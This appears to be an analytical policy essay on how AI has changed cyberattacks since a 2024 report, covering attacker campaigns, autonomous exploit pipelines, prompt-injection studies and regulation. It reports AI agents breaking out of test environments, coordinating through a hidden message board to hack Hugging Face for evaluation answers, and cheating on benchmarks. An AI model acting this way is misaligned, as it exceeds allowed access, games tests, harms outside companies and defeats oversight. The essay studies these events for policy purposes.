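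The agents in this case worked on the attackers' side, whereas Hamin and Scott had imagined malware that made its own decisions inside a victim's network and rarely needed to contact its operators. The group still used command-and-control connections to its victims, and AI monitored those too. The advantage was that being detected set the group back less. In the past, defenders who learned to recognize a group's tools forced it to spend time building new ones. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now rebuild faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". Its argument is about defenses that look for known malware, but defenders can also watch for suspicious behavior, as the reply to BlackMamba pointed out.

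Microsoft had independently described related activity in July 2026, as CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports* notes. In that part of the campaign, the hackers tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi to deliver malware. The Russian case therefore has more outside support than the Chinese one, at least for the hacking, but the detailed evidence of what AI did comes from Anthropic.

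The criminal cases show how fast AI agents can work once they are inside a victim's systems. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The hackers also collected login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Affiliates also stole victims' access keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

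Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from how advanced it looks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) map a year of Anthropic's investigations onto ATT&CK, the catalogue that Hamin and Scott used. They argue that attackers' technical skill and range of techniques may not be good measures of how much risk they pose.

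If that is right, it is a problem for a grid that puts skilled and unskilled attackers in separate rows. But a Russian espionage group and affiliates of an established criminal network are experienced attackers. Anthropic's best-documented cases are better evidence that AI lets a few experienced people do the work of many than that it lets anyone carry out an attack.

### Google's exploit_agent

In September 2026, Google said it had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. In the closest case, which Google described that month, criminals took over an organization's cloud infrastructure, installed a multi-agent attack system there and completed a mass campaign in six hours, ITPro reports.

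On 16 November, Google announced in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* that it had now found such a pipeline on a server the attackers had left exposed. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, connects several agents to a mix of leading commercial LLMs and models the attackers ran themselves. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, infers what flaw the patch fixed, then writes and runs an exploit.

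The same server held data stolen from victims, which suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian, and one described the access keys for AI services as keys for an "exploit_agent pilot". Google did not name a group or a state.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack AI carried out with no human involved at any stage. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts, described it more narrowly as the first example Google had identified of an attacker using LLMs to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access.

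In Hamin and Scott's scheme, those steps mostly belong to the phase of gaining access. The server also held scripts for later work, such as guessing passwords and installing backdoors, but Vanderlee's description does not cover them. A person also had to set the system up and supply the keys. "End to end" therefore seems a bit strong. The important change is that nobody had to approve the step from finding a flaw to exploiting it. A year earlier, the Chinese group's operators had stepped in at that point, among others.

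AI models still produce false output. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October release of patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. But an agent that runs its own exploits can find out which ones fail, and it can keep trying after many failures.

Systems like exploit_agent also "trade stealth for velocity", according to Google (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), and the traffic and code they leave behind make them easier to catch. So far, this kind of autonomy has made attackers more conspicuous, contrary to what Hamin and Scott expected. Google thinks the systems will become stealthier as the models improve.

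The prediction about simple bots has proved more accurate. Attackers can now download open-source agents made for penetration testing, which find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics in response to the target. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Hamin and Scott had associated such bots with less skilled attackers, but Markovic reports that both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with the tools. In the intrusions Riley describes, the tools automated separate steps rather than the whole attack.

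### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. No human attacker directed them. Hamin and Scott had touched on this kind of event in their introduction, writing that hacking would probably be a "key stepping-stone" for an intelligent system escaping its creator's limits. They mentioned this as a worry some people have about superintelligence and did not analyze it further.

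METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

The agents used hacking to get past limits that their maker had set, as in the stepping-stone scenario. But METR's finding suggests that their aim was much narrower than escaping OpenAI's control. The break-in at Hugging Face also matters for the 2024 verdict, which was about what LLMs could do, whoever was using them. People had given the agents a hacking test, but no human attacker guided them through the break-in. The break-in may be clearer evidence of capability than exploit_agent, and it came four months earlier.

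Other companies have had similar incidents. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, attributes Google's case to the same defects in test environments that had caused trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These incidents show that agents can end up attacking real companies when the barriers are faulty, even if nobody wants them to, but they provide little evidence about whether agents could break out of a well-built environment.

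### How common these attacks are

Daniel Miessler's tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents*, separates incidents in which AI did some of the attack work from those in which it played a smaller part. AI did some of the attack work in none of the 27 incidents reported for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025 (16 percent), and 79 of the 177 for 2026 up to 17 November (45 percent). The 2024 figure is consistent with Hamin and Scott's verdict that year.

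The tracker is better evidence that such attacks have increased than of the size of the increase, because it counts published reports, and security companies have more reason to look for AI and publicize it than they did in 2024. It also covers only incidents with a reported connection to AI, so the 45 percent figure is not AI's share of all hacking. Anthropic likewise says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found.

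The evidence for AI's involvement also varies from case to case. Anthropic had records of how the hackers used Claude, and Google had the attackers' server. At the German web host Mittwald, the only sign of AI was the speed of the attack, which is weak evidence because ordinary scripts are fast too. Speed was more useful evidence for Anthropic in 2025 because the company already knew that Claude was involved and was trying to judge how closely people were directing Claude.

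Published reports must also miss some attacks, especially those by groups that run models on their own hardware. Google might not have learned about exploit_agent, which partly relied on locally run models, if its operators had secured their server.

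## The four policy recommendations and what became of them

Hamin and Scott end with four recommendations: test leading models for hacking ability, protect the development of open models, work on labels for AI-generated content, and prepare for autonomous agents. Much of this is advice on carrying out the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which ended less than a year after the report came out.

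### Testing leading models

Hamin and Scott wanted governments to build tests around the distinctions in their own analysis, which a single "cyber risk" score would hide. Testers would check which attack phases a model can help with and whether it can link several phases together by itself. They would also compare it with what experienced hackers can already do with existing tools, and with what beginners can do with easy ones.

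Hamin and Scott also wanted results for each model with and without its safeguards. Beginners in their experiment had often got around refusals by rephrasing, so they advised policymakers to presume that safeguards "do little to change the baseline risk" until developers prove otherwise. That presumption is a sensible starting point for a test, though it may overstate the risk from a model that people can use only through its developer's servers. Refusals slow attackers down a little, and the developer can close their accounts.

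Hamin and Scott also wanted laws to help universities, civil society groups and auditors test the most advanced models, because a researcher who publishes unfavorable results may lose access as long as companies decide who gets it. The report also called for the US government to publish as much as it safely could of what companies report to it.

Hamin and Scott thought lawmakers should consider requiring tests before release if models became much better at high-risk tasks. Their example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a medical device off the US market until its maker shows that it has managed the cybersecurity risks. Because the maker has to show this, the agency doesn't need to write a single set of tests for all devices. The 2023 executive order required companies to report test results but did not explain how the government would stop a dangerous release.

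The comparison with medical devices is weak. The FDA can assess whether a device is secure enough for its stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses to assess it against. Skill at finding security flaws also helps attackers and defenders alike, so legally requiring approval before release would delay defenders too. An American requirement would do little about a foreign developer who puts a model online for anyone to download. Even a good test could miss abilities that people discover only after release.

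President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. In 2024, Hamin had joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) describes the order's effects on NASA. CAISI's home page on the NIST site is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though NIST still uses the older name in places.

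CAISI's role changed along with its name. It leads unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", including cybersecurity, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Leading companies let it evaluate their most capable models before release, but NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes this as voluntary.

In June 2026, the administration moved partway back toward the 2023 approach. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the shift to models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious flaws by themselves and at scale. Hamin and Scott had written that better zero-day discovery and the autonomous linking of attack phases might justify more urgent action.

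The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), has agencies create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also bars the use of these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so they are far weaker than an FDA-style approval requirement.

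The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Even without a licensing law, the government can evidently put a lot of pressure on a company, but other developers can't easily tell from one case what would get their own models suspended.

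The scheme is also much more secretive than Hamin and Scott wanted. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. That would provide outside review without publishing the tests, some of which could help attackers.

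The EU and California impose stronger legal duties. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. In Congress, one bill would require testing of certain models before deployment, and a draft of another would set rules for the security testing of leading models.

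Hamin's later work at CAISI concerns whether such tests measure what they are supposed to. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search records of past tests for cases where an agent exploited a gap between a task's purpose and its design. Some agents looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. On CAISI's internal test of agents' ability to exploit known flaws, some simply crashed the server by overloading it. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of the records from that test, compared with 0.3 percent or less on each of the other benchmarks they checked.

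These rates are lower bounds, and they are small enough that cheating probably hasn't distorted most comparisons between models. But cheating would matter more if a legal threshold depended on the score. A model could exceed the threshold by finding the answers online, and regulators would then restrict it for a skill it might not have. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records, closing loopholes and giving agents clear rules. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose investigation indicated that they were after the answers to a cybersecurity test.

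### Open models

The second recommendation is to keep safety rules compatible with open release unless there is evidence of a "step-change" in how much models help hackers. It follows from the report's recurring finding that a phishing email looks like an ordinary business email, and a script that searches files looks the same whoever asked for it. Blocking all such output would make a model useless for honest work, so hackers can still get much of what they need from closed models. If safeguards on closed models do little to stop hackers, releasing open models without them adds little risk.

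Hamin and Scott therefore told policymakers to be skeptical when a large lab says that an advanced model is safe on its own servers but would be dangerous as a competitor's open release. They said the lab should first prove that its safeguards work. They thought the EU was largely right to require testing of the most capable models, including open ones, while sparing smaller developers most of the burden. They also suggested grants and technical help for developers of open models who have to meet testing standards.

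This argument is about refusals, but a company running its own model can also monitor how people use it. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign that way and closed the accounts. Nobody can monitor a model this way when it runs on an attacker's own machine, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Hamin acknowledged the problem in *AI in Cyber and Software Security*, an August 2024 DFRLab brief written with Jennifer Lin and Trey Herr. They wrote that more study was needed to show that open models carry much more "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what closed models already create, but that the difference might grow as models and safeguards improved.

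It is hard to deny that there has now been a step-change in the best closed models. In early 2024, LLMs did not appear to outperform existing tools at finding flaws, but two years later Claude Code could complete whole attack chains in RAND's tests. The public evidence for a step-change in open models is thinner. The criminals behind exploit_agent ran some models themselves, which shows that locally run models are useful to attackers, but they also used leading commercial ones, and it isn't clear which models did the difficult parts. If local models had been enough, the criminals would have had less reason to pay for or steal access to the others.

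Restrictions would also have drawbacks for defenders. According to the DFRLab brief, open models help keep security tools cheap, which matters most to small businesses and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Researchers can also modify these models and measure how far to trust them. A restriction in one country would be easy to avoid. For example, a US rule could hardly have stopped the Chinese company Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that CAISI assessed in 2026, in China.

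By the report's own standard, there is now a good case for testing the most capable models before anyone releases them openly, because an open release can't be undone. The case for restricting much less capable models is much weaker.

US policy has stayed close to the report's position. In a July 2024 study required by the 2023 order, the Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict the models for the time being. The 2026 order's ban on compulsory approval covers the "publication" and "distribution" of models. Hamin and Scott had also asked the government to involve open-source developers in designing the rules, but Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these developers were largely left out when companies previewed the new framework.

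### Labelling AI-generated content

Faked audio and video were the report's clearest present danger, so the third recommendation is to speed up work on identifying AI-generated content. Hamin and Scott compared three methods:

- Detection means examining a recording for signs that AI produced it. It needs no cooperation from the developer, but its accuracy was poor.
- Watermarking means having the AI system embed a hidden mark in whatever it produces. Researchers had broken many proposed watermarks, foreign developers might not use them, and people running an open model could switch them off.
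- Provenance certification works the other way round, by attaching a cryptographic signature to genuine content. Hamin and Scott thought this might be the most robust method, but cameras, editing software and social media sites would all have to support it.

Hamin and Scott recommended funding research into all three, followed by common standards, because platforms would struggle to check a different watermark from every company. They also wanted prototypes for email and video calls, including encrypted ones. To help pay for this, they suggested taxing AI companies, as a pollution tax would, for the damage that synthetic content does to the "information environment".

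A pollution tax works best when a company pays in proportion to the pollution it causes. Hamin and Scott did not explain how to measure the harm from synthetic content, and a flat tax on AI companies would charge careful and careless developers the same amount. That tax would raise money for research but give companies little reason to prevent abuse.

Labels also have limited value against fraud, because criminals can choose tools that don't add them. The DFRLab brief says disclosure laws "will not stop criminals" but still calls them an easy win for advertising and business. Provenance avoids this problem only if people distrust anything unsigned, which won't happen while most genuine recordings have no signature. A rule that large payments need confirmation through another channel may better protect an employee on a video call with a fake executive.

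Of the four recommendations, lawmakers have nevertheless done the most on labelling. The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. This requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market until February 2027. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. From August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool.

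C2PA, which Hamin and Scott had already cited, is an industry standard for provenance. Its signatures can show where a file came from and how someone edited it, but not whether what it depicts is true. The laws mostly regulate companies that make or publish content, so they do less about the phone and video calls that fraudsters use.

### Preparing for autonomous agents

The fourth recommendation was the most speculative in 2024, when AI agents were still unreliable. Because laws and technical standards take years to develop, Hamin and Scott asked governments to start early on three subjects: a web that can handle agents, liability for the damage agents do, and international norms for autonomous cyber weapons.

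For the web, Hamin and Scott suggested research into having bots declare that they are AI and giving them safe ways to use websites. Since malicious bots might not comply, the alternative was to let people prove they are human without giving up their privacy. That would still not stop a person from lending their credentials to an AI agent.

NIST is working on parts of this problem. The agenda of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), where Hamin was a panelist, lists "agent identities" among the agency's projects. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued the same month, CAISI asked developers and researchers how to limit what agents can access, manage their interactions with websites and other agents, and track their traffic on the open internet. It did not ask about the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.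 CAISI mainly wanted to make legitimate agents secure enough for wider use, whereas Hamin and Scott were at least as worried about hostile ones.

Much of CAISI's work on agents deals with hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an agent will read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and a new one designed for that model 81 percent, so a model can look secure simply because the test is old.

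Hamin was one of many co-authors of a much larger study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It analyzed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

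Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so the rates may be too high. But attackers can try many times. If attempts were independent, a 0.5 percent success rate would give about a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which worked on the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones.

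Hijacking also shows why liability is difficult to assign. If a malicious website tricks someone's agent into leaking a customer database, the website's owner is to blame but may be impossible to find. The model's developer could have trained it to resist better, the maker of the agent software could have limited its access, and the user could have supervised it. Hamin and Scott did not say who should be liable. They warned that without clear rules, everyone would disclaim responsibility, as software vendors have long done. The DFRLab brief goes a little further and suggests shifting more of the burden of safe use to the makers of AI systems.

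California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state says the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants.

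OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also points to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since. Similar incidents at other labs support the first point, but they also make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected this one.

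The case may not settle the question Hamin and Scott raised. OpenAI both made the models and ran the test, so the court won't have to divide responsibility between a developer and an independent user. The state is also relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A win for California could still affect how labs test agents, but it would not settle who is liable when a customer's agent attacks someone.

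Hamin and Scott recommended that the US and its allies agree on international norms for how states may use autonomous cyber weapons. They pointed to the Pentagon's approval process for autonomous physical weapons, which does not cover cyber weapons. Autonomy is hard to define in software, since computer worms have long spread without anyone directing each step. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can't count software as they can missiles, and a state can deny that it carried out an attack.

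Executive Order 14409 contains nothing about such norms. The Congressional Research Service also describes a memorandum that Trump issued three days after signing the order, to speed up the use of AI for national security. The memorandum requires the AI systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a domestic standard that does not bind other states.
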